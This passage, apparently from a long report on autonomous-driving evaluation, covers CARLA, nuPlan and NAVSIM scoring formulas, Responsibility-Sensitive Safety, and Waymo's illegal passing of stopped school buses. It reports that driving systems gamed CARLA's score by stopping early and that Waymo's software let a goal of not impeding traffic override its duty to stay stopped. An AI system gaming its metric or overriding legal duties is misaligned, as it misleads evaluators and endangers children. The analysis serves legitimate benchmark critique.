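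The second version also had long routes, with around 100 hazards each. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that on such routes a car could raise its score by giving up. Route completion grows steadily with distance, while the infraction penalty shrinks exponentially. If I is the average penalty multiplier per kilometre, L is the route length in kilometres and x is the fraction completed, the expected score is roughly:

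100 × x × I^(xL)

If infractions multiply the score by an average factor of I per kilometre, the expected driving score is highest when the car stops after −1/ln(I) kilometres, provided the route is longer than that. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own software, so its best stopping point is about 1.18 km. On routes of about 10 km, stopping early raises the expected score whenever I is below 0.907, which is roughly the value for a car that hits another vehicle every five kilometres and commits no other infractions.

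In one test, a car that kept driving completed 68.5% of the route on average and scored 0.96. The same car scored 5.10 when it was made to stop permanently after 1.5 km, although it completed only 11.5% of the route and drove no better.

None of the leading entries had completed more than 18.1% of the official test routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". That conclusion may be too strong, since a car that gets stuck also completes little of its route.

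They proposed multiplying route completion by I itself, so that the penalty depends on how often the car commits infractions rather than on how many it accumulates. CARLA chose a different fix. Its organisers announced that participants were looking for "the best possible moment to stop" instead of improving their software, and changed the formula from March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current version:

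infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficients)

Each infraction adds its coefficient to the sum: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The table compares the resulting penalties with the original ones.

| Infraction | Original, once | Original, twice | Version 2.1, once | Version 2.1, twice |
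|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Running two stop signs now carries a slightly smaller penalty than hitting a wall, and running two red lights carries a slightly smaller one than hitting a pedestrian. Running four stop signs carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian.

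The new formula removes the main reason to stop early. On a 10 km route, a car that hits one other vehicle per kilometre scores 7.2 under the old formula if it stops after two kilometres and 0.6 if it finishes. Under the new formula, the scores are 8.3 and 12.5.

That holds for a car whose infractions are spread evenly along the route. A car that detects a hazard ahead can still score higher by stopping. If it has driven 90% of the route cleanly, stopping scores 90, while finishing scores 100 without a collision and 50 if it hits a pedestrian. Stopping therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance of hitting the pedestrian is above 20%. At 15%, the benchmark rewards driving on, much like the training rewards that penalised crashes too lightly.

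Some researchers still use multiplied penalties. Bench2Drive, a separate CARLA benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one hazard each, so a driving system gains little by stopping early. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports Bench2Drive results scored with multiplied penalties.

### nuPlan's rule for fault

CARLA's published criteria contain no test of fault. nuPlan, which the driverless-car company Motional built from about 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities, does have one. It sorts collisions into five types:

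| Type of collision | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle is stationary | No |
| The ego vehicle hits something stationary | Yes |
| The front of the moving ego vehicle hits something moving | Yes |
| Something moving hits the rear of the moving ego vehicle | No |
| The moving ego vehicle and something moving touch at the sides | Only if the ego vehicle is not fully within one lane |

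The rule exists partly because the other cars in the simulation may be replaying a recording. If the software drives more slowly than the human driver in the recording did, the car behind will run into it, and the software should not be blamed for that. nuPlan also has a mode in which simulated vehicles brake for the car ahead, but pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths in both modes.

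Like the at-fault rules in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, nuPlan's rule misses some dangerous driving, such as pulling into a tiny gap and being hit from behind. Under nuPlan's rule, a moving car is also not at fault if it clips a pedestrian with its side while staying in its lane. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman similarly writes that public claims of "no fatal crashes" and "no at-fault fatal crashes" are "two quite different things".

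Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how nuPlan combines fault with everything else:

scenario score = collision × drivable area × direction × minimum progress × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The collision term is 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, so the whole scenario scores 0. This is much stricter than CARLA, where a car can hit a pedestrian and keep half its points. The collision term is 0.5 after hitting one object such as a traffic cone, and 0 after hitting several. The minimum-progress term is 0 if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance the human driver did.

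Karnchanachari and colleagues call the scoring an "initial proposal" that they tuned by hand, and acknowledge that it rewards conservative driving. A car that avoids collisions and stays on the road may score higher than one that drives more like a person.

### NAVSIM and its extended score

nuPlan's simulation gives the software object positions instead of camera images. NAVSIM tests software that works from the sensor data itself, using recordings derived from nuPlan. The software sees a real scene and plans the next four seconds once, with no chance to correct its course. In the first version, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, all other traffic replayed its recorded movements. The score was:

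PDM Score = collision × drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, after the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) give a fault rule close to nuPlan's, but they also count side contact within an intersection against the ego vehicle. They left out traffic lights because the labels often wrongly showed the human driver running a red light. Software could therefore run a red light in NAVSIM without losing points for it.

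Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the second version and its extended score:

Extended PDM Score = collision × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency) / 16

"Consistency" here refers to a term called extended comfort, which compares successive plans to detect abrupt changes between them. The new version also tests whether software can recover from its own errors. It generates images of the same scene from slightly different positions and speeds, has the software plan again from each, and gives more weight to results from starting points closest to where the first plan ended. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of these results.

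Cao and colleagues dealt with the bad labels by ignoring any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This also allows sensible exceptions, such as entering the oncoming lane to pass a parked van. But the filter ignores the reason for the violation, so if the human crossed the line for two seconds to pass the van, software that stays on the wrong side for all four seconds loses no points under the direction term. The filter also applies to collisions, so a badly placed box in the recording could excuse a real error, though the NAVSIM team removed most such scenes in advance.

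The benchmarks differ in how they score a car that never moves relative to one that crashes halfway along its route. In CARLA, the car that never moves scores 0, while a car that hits another vehicle halfway and goes no further scores about 30. In nuPlan, both score 0. In the first version of NAVSIM, the car that crashes scores 0, while the car that never moves can score 0.58 because it gets full marks for comfort and time to collision.

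### What a good score predicts

These scores are practical because road tests are expensive and risky, and no two are alike. A public formula also stops each team from choosing its own. Dauner and colleagues found that papers using nuScenes, an older dataset, reported "collision rates" that differed in which objects they counted and how they averaged the results. CARLA's stated purpose is fair and reproducible comparison. Researchers who want to know which of two designs drives better do not need the score to equal a crash rate.

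Some benchmarks produce more repeatable scores than others. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the same software's score could differ by more than one point between CARLA submissions, when the best published score they listed was 6.9. NAVSIM avoids most of this variation and needs far less computation because it does not run an interactive simulation.

A score that takes less computation is useful only if it agrees with closed-loop tests, in which the software's actions change what it encounters next. Cao and colleagues compared a reduced form of their extended score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. Their two-stage test accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage test.

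*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems' published scores on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both. NAVSIM's collision term alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress term. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had no significant relationship with closed-loop scores.

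All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little to rank them by, and Bench2Drive itself gives points for completing the route. The results therefore don't show that progress matters more than avoiding collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but the scoring protocol they used excludes those penalties from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the systems that ranked above it in Bench2Drive.

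Both studies compare one simulation with another, so neither tests whether a higher score means fewer crashes on the road. A score can rise even when simulated crashes become more frequent. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a new way of choosing trajectories raised the average score in AlpaSim, a photorealistic simulator, even though collision rates rose slightly. The car made more progress and left the road less often, which outweighed the extra collisions in the score.

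Developers also use the scores to train their models. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the PDM Score in both its training reward and its evaluation, so any gap in the formula affects both the driving and the test. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that its model scored close to human level on the first version of NAVSIM, which did not penalise running red lights.

Averaging scores across scenarios can also hide frequent collisions. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) describes a nuPlan planner that collided in 68 scenarios, roughly 7% of a standard test set. Since a scenario cannot score below 0, those collisions lowered the planner's average by at most about seven points out of 100. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, so a human driver who crashed at that rate would have an accident every few minutes. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a later version of nuPlan built around reactive traffic, makes such failures easier to see by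 also reporting the share of scenarios that score above zero.

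## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: from not crashing to not causing a crash

nuPlan and NAVSIM assign fault after a simulated collision, mostly from where the vehicles touched and whether they were moving. A car on the road needs rules it can follow before anything touches. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such rules under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. RSS does not require a car to avoid every crash. It requires the car never to cause one, and it defines "cause" through distances, speeds and braking rates that software can check continuously.

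### A requirement no car can meet

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a motorway with other vehicles close on all sides. They call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any later time. No action is absolutely safe here, because the car cannot stop the others from driving into it. Every highway with more than two lanes leads to such positions, so forbidding them "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

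They also doubted that a developer could show that a car is safe enough by counting its crashes. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and assumed that society would want machines to be 1,000 times safer. Testing whether a car meets that standard would take about 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Waymo had logged 271 million driverless miles by mid-2026, which is less than 1% of that distance but about nine times the 30 million miles needed, by the same reasoning, to compare a car with human drivers.

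Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Human drivers make assumptions about the worst that others will reasonably do, because they could not drive at all if they prepared for everything others could physically do. RSS turns those assumptions into numbers. The resulting rules have to agree with human judgement about who is responsible while still allowing normal driving. A rule that a lane change must never affect anyone else, for example, would be careful, but a car that followed it would block traffic.

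RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Most of the work lies in defining terms such as "recklessly".

### Safe distance and proper response

The simplest case has one lane and two cars, both driving forwards. The gap between them is safe if the rear car could still stop in time after the worst events that the model allows. In that worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car accelerates until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as it has to. The formula is:

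safe distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is 0. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (rho): the response time, before the rear car starts to brake
- a: the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time
- b_min: the least braking that the rear car must then apply
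- b_max: the hardest braking that the rear car must expect from the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The rear car must then make a "proper response". For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than b_max.

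Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

1. Before braking, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s.
2. Braking from that speed takes 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 m.
3. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m.
4. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

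That is a gap of 2.2 seconds, slightly longer than the two-second rule of thumb. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Safe distance | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m | 2.4 s |
| The front car's braking has no limit | 68 m | 3.4 s |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m | 1.2 s |

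If there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake, its stopping distance in the formula becomes zero, and the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. But any finite limit leaves some real events outside the model. If the limit is set at 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, it stops in 5 m less than the formula allows for. A rear car that started 43 m behind and did no more than the rules required would hit it at about 23 km/h.

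### Why the rule works

The proof that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead is an induction from one safe moment to the next:

1. The rear car may set off only when the situation is not dangerous, so it starts from a safe moment.
2. The gap cannot shrink to nothing without first becoming smaller than the safe distance. While the gap stays safe, there is no collision.
3. When the situation becomes dangerous, the rear car makes the proper response. By the definition of safe distance, it either regains a safe gap or stops, without a collision.
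4. If the gap is safe again, the argument returns to step 2. If the car has stopped, it has to wait for a safe gap before setting off, which returns the argument to step 1.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. Once the cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder. The gap then shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. This step requires b_min to be smaller than b_max.

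On a busy road, the car repeats the check for each vehicle around it. Each check may limit its acceleration, and the car follows the strictest limit. This works because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an extra rule that a car should speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. Under that rule, if the vehicle in front were also braking, the car would have to accelerate and brake at once.

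They extend the argument to several lanes, junctions and pedestrians, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. Many people on real roads won't, so the more useful result is that every collision between two road users who can see each other involves at least one who failed to respond properly. Under RSS, that road user is responsible.

### "Whoever hits from behind is at fault"

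The everyday version of the first rule is that a driver who hits another car from behind is to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with this version and then find cases where it gives the wrong answer.

In one case, two cars are driving slowly up a hill. The front car slows, begins to roll backwards and hits the car behind. The cars meet front to rear, as in any rear-end crash, but common sense blames the car that rolled. In another case, a driver approaches a stationary car at a safe distance, and it suddenly reverses at speed towards a parking space.

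They fix this by dropping the words "front" and "rear" when two cars are moving towards each other. Both cars must then brake, and the safe distance must leave room for both to stop. The car travelling against the direction of the lane must brake harder than the other.

Under the new definition, a situation can become unsafe even if the approaching driver does nothing differently. With the same parameters as before, a car rolling at 5 m/s towards a stationary car 12 m ahead is in a safe situation, because the safe distance is about 8 m. If the other car were reversing at 3 m/s, and the approaching car had to brake at only 3 m/s², the safe distance would be about 14 m. Both cars would then have to respond, and if only the approaching driver did so, the reversing driver would be responsible for a collision.

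Cutting in needs a different fix, because the car that cuts in may also be damaged at the rear. RSS therefore adds a safe sideways distance, which allows for small wobbles in normal driving. A situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, but they are not in danger while each stays in its lane.

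Responsibility then depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car was following another in the same lane and the lengthwise gap became unsafe, the car behind must brake. If two cars were in neighbouring lanes and one moved across, the sideways gap became unsafe last, so that car must stop moving across. A car that pulls into a tiny gap and gets hit from behind is therefore responsible under RSS, although nuPlan does not count it as at fault. It has broken the RSS rule even if no collision follows, so RSS can flag the cut-in that definitions based on contact or damage miss.

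### Right of way

Under RSS, a green light gives a route priority, but a driver who has enough room to stop must still brake for a car stuck in the junction. The same applies to a pedestrian who steps out against a red signal while the car is still at a safe distance. If the car is too close to stop when the pedestrian steps out, it is not responsible.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* tests these definitions against 37 crash types that account for about 99.4% of US light-vehicle crashes. It covers only those involving more than one road user, which leaves out collisions with stationary objects, such as Waymo's crash into a utility pole.

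Some RSS verdicts are debatable. Suppose a car creeps out from a stop sign into the path of another car that has time to brake but doesn't. Under RSS, the driver with priority can be solely to blame. Mobileye accepts that people would often put some blame on the car that crept out too. It argues that RSS never clears the automated car where people would blame it, because an automated car with priority will still brake. That argument works only when the automated car has priority, since the same rule clears an automated car that creeps out.

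### People and cars out of sight

The fourth rule is harder to express mathematically, because a car cannot measure its distance to someone it has not detected. The strictest approach would be to assume that every hidden space contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed.

Mobileye shows what this would mean beside a row of parked cars. A child running at 10 km/h might come out from behind any of them, and the camera might not see the child until the car is within 0.3 m of the child's path. Even at 1 m/s, the car needs more than 0.4 m to stop. It would therefore have to drive at less than 1 m/s, slower than most people walk, even with 5 m between it and the parked cars. (The calculation assumes that the child needs about 15 m to stop. The parameters given for the child produce about 5 m, which would still be too far for a child running out close to the car.)

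Mobileye considers this too defensive and offers a different test. The car must have been travelling at a reasonable speed for the road. Once the child comes into view, the car must not accelerate, and it must brake until it stops or hits the child. Its average speed over that period must also be lower than the child's, so it must travel a shorter distance than the child does. If the car meets all these conditions, the child is responsible for the collision under this test. Many people would hesitate to call the child responsible, although the conditions on the car are strict.

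When one vehicle hides another, it can be unclear who is responsible for a crash. For example, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment around a third car that has stopped in the lane. The following car cannot swerve and hits the stopped one. RSS allows the following driver to assume that the leading driver was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead, so that driver is not to blame. The leading driver broke the rules but hit neither car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether the leading driver can be blamed for a crash between the other two.

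### Later work on the proof

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, restated RSS in terms that logicians use. Each rule pairs a condition that software can check now with a response that will keep the car out of collisions if it begins while the condition holds. The software can therefore judge future safety from current positions and speeds. The proof assumes that other road users behave responsibly, and the car must guarantee that it does too.

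The pair also suggests how to use RSS with software that nobody can verify, such as a large neural network. The network drives until the condition is about to fail, and then a monitor hands control to a much simpler program that carries out the proper response. Only the monitor and the simple program need a proof. However, the proof covers only the kinds of situation for which someone has written a rule, and in all others the network drives without a guarantee. Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take an enormous effort.

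In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked part of the mathematics with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. They also proved that the safe distances are as short as possible. If a car starts any closer, some behaviour the model allows leads to a crash.

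The proofs for the lengthwise rules rely on the fact that a car has to stop before it can go from driving forwards to reversing. The sideways rules were left for later because a car can go from drifting left to drifting right without stopping.

Strauss and Mitsch also used the verified model to produce a monitor for simulated cars. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that point, when braking would still have prevented the collision.

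The proof assumes that b_min is no greater than b_max, and an engineer could easily break this assumption by accident. An automated car can often brake harder than a human driver, so an engineer might reasonably raise b_min above b_max. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the rear car could then hit the front car while both are braking, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If b_min is 8 m/s² and b_max is 4 m/s² in the earlier example, the formula gives a safe distance of 0, but the rear car needs about 2.4 m. The paper adds a second calculation for such cases.

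### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, because these determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. Mobileye gives a larger role to industry and standards bodies, with regulators helping them to agree. The values chosen affect the safe distance. Hasuo quotes a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s² from another study. With these values and the same braking rates, the safe distance in the example falls from 43 m to 34 m.

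The engineering standards body IEEE took up the question in a project called P2846. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the project set out to define a formal model for vehicle decision-making, and Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, led the working group. The standard published in April 2022, IEEE 2846-2022, only lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must take into account, and leaves the choice of model open (IEEE, 2022).

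In an overview from shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It sets out seven kinds of situation, including following another road user, meeting a pedestrian who is crossing, and approaching a junction with a blocked view, and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. For example, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard a vehicle being followed can brake. The overview gives a symbol for this maximum, which is b_max in RSS, but no value.

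The overview mentions a German regulation that allows an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Other limits are harder to choose. The pedestrian speeds that the working group collected range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running, about as fast as the world's best sprinters. Assuming the maximum everywhere would make city driving almost impossible.

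One way to choose the limits is to measure how road users behave. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits for four of the situations from recorded traffic. Data can only show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², though, and someone still has to decide how rare an event must be before a car may ignore it.

According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, a 2024 guidance document explains how to select and validate values, and the group has also completed an amendment to the standard. The page warns that following either the standard or the guidance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard does not prescribe a conformity test or any behaviour for the ego vehicle, so two vehicles that both conform to it might still be unsafe together.

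Researchers still use RSS itself, partly because it gives them a ready-made boundary between safe and unsafe. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses it to generate difficult test situations for driving software. RSS's distances proved too cautious for this purpose, because a good test should be hard but physically possible to survive. *ScenePilot* therefore replaced the assumed braking and acceleration limits with vehicles' physical limits.

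*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that do some of their computing on remote machines. Response time is an obvious concern here. In the earlier example, an extra tenth of a second adds nearly 4 m to the safe distance.

### Ice, hills and faulty measurements

The formula assumes that the car has an accurate estimate of its braking ability. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, list many reasons why the estimate might be wrong, including worn tyres, hot brakes, wet brake discs and a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity also cancels about 1 m/s² of braking for both cars, which increases the safe distance in the example from 43 m to nearly 60 m.

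Ice has a much larger effect. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a good surface, Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe distance of about 40 m. If the rear car is on ice and the front car still has good grip, the distance rises to about 695 m. This can happen even on one stretch of road, for instance if the front car's tyres are on a cleared track and the rear car's are not. A car that always kept the longer distance, even on dry summer roads, would be too cautious to be useful.

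Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as "flat, dry road" or "possible ice patches", each with its own limits. Engineers can then prove safety within each category. The car still has to identify the right category, but it can use indirect evidence. For example, it can assume there is ice on a bridge in near-freezing weather, or expect a child to follow a ball rolling into the street. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like "shuffling uncertainty around". It does at least separate what engineers can prove from what the car has to estimate, but they left the mathematics of switching between categories for future work.

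Errors in perception cause a similar problem. If the software mistakes a plastic bag for a stopped car, a car travelling at 20 m/s will start its proper response 68 m away. If the software fails to detect a real stopped car, it won't start a proper response. In both cases, the proof holds only for the scene the software perceived, which differs from the real road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that developers can test sensing separately, on recorded data, and that every object should be visible to at least two independent systems. If each system fails about once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This makes the testing manageable, but only if the failures are independent, and heavy rain or an unusual object could make both systems fail at once.

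*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post defending this approach, proposes combining measured sensor failure rates with a proof that the car obeys RSS. The author later added exceptions to the safety claim, including meteors, pedestrians who jump out where there is no crosswalk, and other illegal acts. Pedestrians who cross illegally are an ordinary part of city driving.

### Obeying the rules before a foreseeable crash

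RSS lets the front car brake at any rate up to b_max, for any reason. An automated car that brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag has therefore followed the basic rule, and a driver following only 20 m behind who hits it is responsible. But many people follow that closely, so the crash is foreseeable. It resembles the two Zoox crashes in which a motorcyclist ran into a robotaxi that had braked unexpectedly.

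The fifth rule offers a partial defence. When another road user fails to respond properly, the car must take evasive action if it can do so without breaking the basic rules towards anyone else. Here that could mean easing off the brakes, since nothing solid is in the way. But the car has to classify the bag as harmless, and RSS has no measure of that.

A more basic objection is that RSS gives a car no duty to prevent two others from hitting each other, because the car checks only its own distance from each vehicle. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of the RSS rules into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions. (They left out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague, although the 2017 paper gives mathematical definitions for both.) In their logic, a car that could refrain from bringing about a crash between two others, but chooses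 not to refrain, has brought it about. They conclude that RSS permits a car to facilitate a crash.

One of their examples is a car that suddenly moves across two lanes and makes another driver overreact. If the car moved into an unsafe gap, it broke the RSS rule on cutting in, so the objection applies only when the gap was technically safe. In their other, stronger example, a car brakes repeatedly, the driver behind brakes each time, and eventually a third driver hits the second, even though the first car has kept every distance that RSS requires of it.

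Cruise's software had a similar gap in San Francisco, where it did not check whether the Nissan would hit the pedestrian. Requiring a car to account for collisions between other road users would be difficult in RSS, because the car would have to consider those road users together, and both the proof and the quick calculations depend on considering them one at a time.

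## Waymo and the stopped school bus

A car can keep every distance that RSS requires and hit nobody, yet still break the law by driving past a school bus that is picking up children. All 50 US states prohibit passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses at least 24 times in Austin, Texas, between August 2025 and January 2026, without a collision.

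### What the law requires

Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* applies to a driver approaching, from either direction, a school bus that has stopped to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus has its warning signals on, the driver must stop before reaching it and may not proceed until one of three things happens:

- the bus moves off
- the bus driver signals the other driver to go
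- the signals stop

The main exception is for a bus on a separate roadway, such as one on the far side of a physical barrier. A left-turn lane between the two directions of traffic doesn't count as a separation. A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250.

The section applies whether or not a child is in view, and whether or not the driver could get past without hitting anyone. Its purpose is still to protect children. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023 (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). A bus can hide a child completely until the child steps out, a situation that RSS handles poorly. Under the school bus law, drivers only have to watch the signals, which the bus driver controls, rather than estimate where children might be.

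Reacting quickly does not fully replace stopping. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. No school bus seems to have been involved. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

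A planner whose only safety goal is to avoid contact will often drive past a stopped school bus. In the toy cost function used earlier, waiting 30 seconds adds 30 to the cost, while driving past adds 1,000 times the chance of contact. The planner therefore drives past whenever it estimates that chance to be below 3%, as it will at almost any bus stop where its sensors show a clear path.

### Atlanta and Austin

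On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta, Georgia, came out of a side street facing the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then turned briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus. It turned left across the front, near students who were getting off, and left again to drive down the whole length of the other side. It passed both the bus's front crossing arm and the stop arm on its left side without touching the bus.

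NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. Its standing order on crash reporting didn't require Waymo to report it, because no vehicle had hit anything. On 17 October, the agency opened an investigation, PE25013. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents.

The Austin school district (Austin ISD) had a better way of finding illegal passes because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide which passes were violations. The district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, in its letter to the company dated 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code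 § 545.066 and Austin City Code*. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". Four days later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

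On 3 December, the agency followed up with a formal list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It defined the behaviour under investigation as passing a school bus that was preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, or passing one at any time while its stop arm was out. The definition does not require contact, injury or a child in the road. It is also wider than the Texas rule because it covers a bus whose stop arm has only begun to move.

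### Two goals for the same bus

Waymo announced a recall two days later and filed it on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, covers 3,067 vehicles. According to the report, the software did stop for school buses, but a defect meant that a car that had stopped, or was stopping, could set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

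Waymo had also designed features to keep its cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and that it should therefore move. These features led a car to pass a school bus that was unloading children.

The software had these features before the problem appeared. Waymo traces the problem to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a waiting Waymo car as blocking other vehicles. Waymo does not explain what the new predictions were, or how the software weighed staying stopped against getting out of the way. It describes the remedy as software that does not "prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles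 over appropriately remaining stationary" for a bus with its signals on, which implies that the old version sometimes did.

Texas law already settles this conflict. A driver who believes they are blocking a school bus must still wait until the bus moves, its driver waves them on, or its signals stop. Even when an ambulance approaches with its siren and lights on, drivers must pull over to the right-hand edge of the road and stop.

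This failure differs from most of those described so far. The CARLA reward had almost no penalty for a wreck, and Cruise's software had no input for a person under the car. Waymo's software did include the duty to stop for a school bus, but another goal could override that duty before it had ended. A tester who checked only that the car stopped would have missed the defect. To find it, the tester had to keep watching until the bus put its signals away, and repeat the test after a change to the prediction software that seemed unrelated to school buses.

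The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, which fairly describes cars that stopped and then drove on. Hafezizadeh added that some cars did not stop at all, which the recall explains less well.

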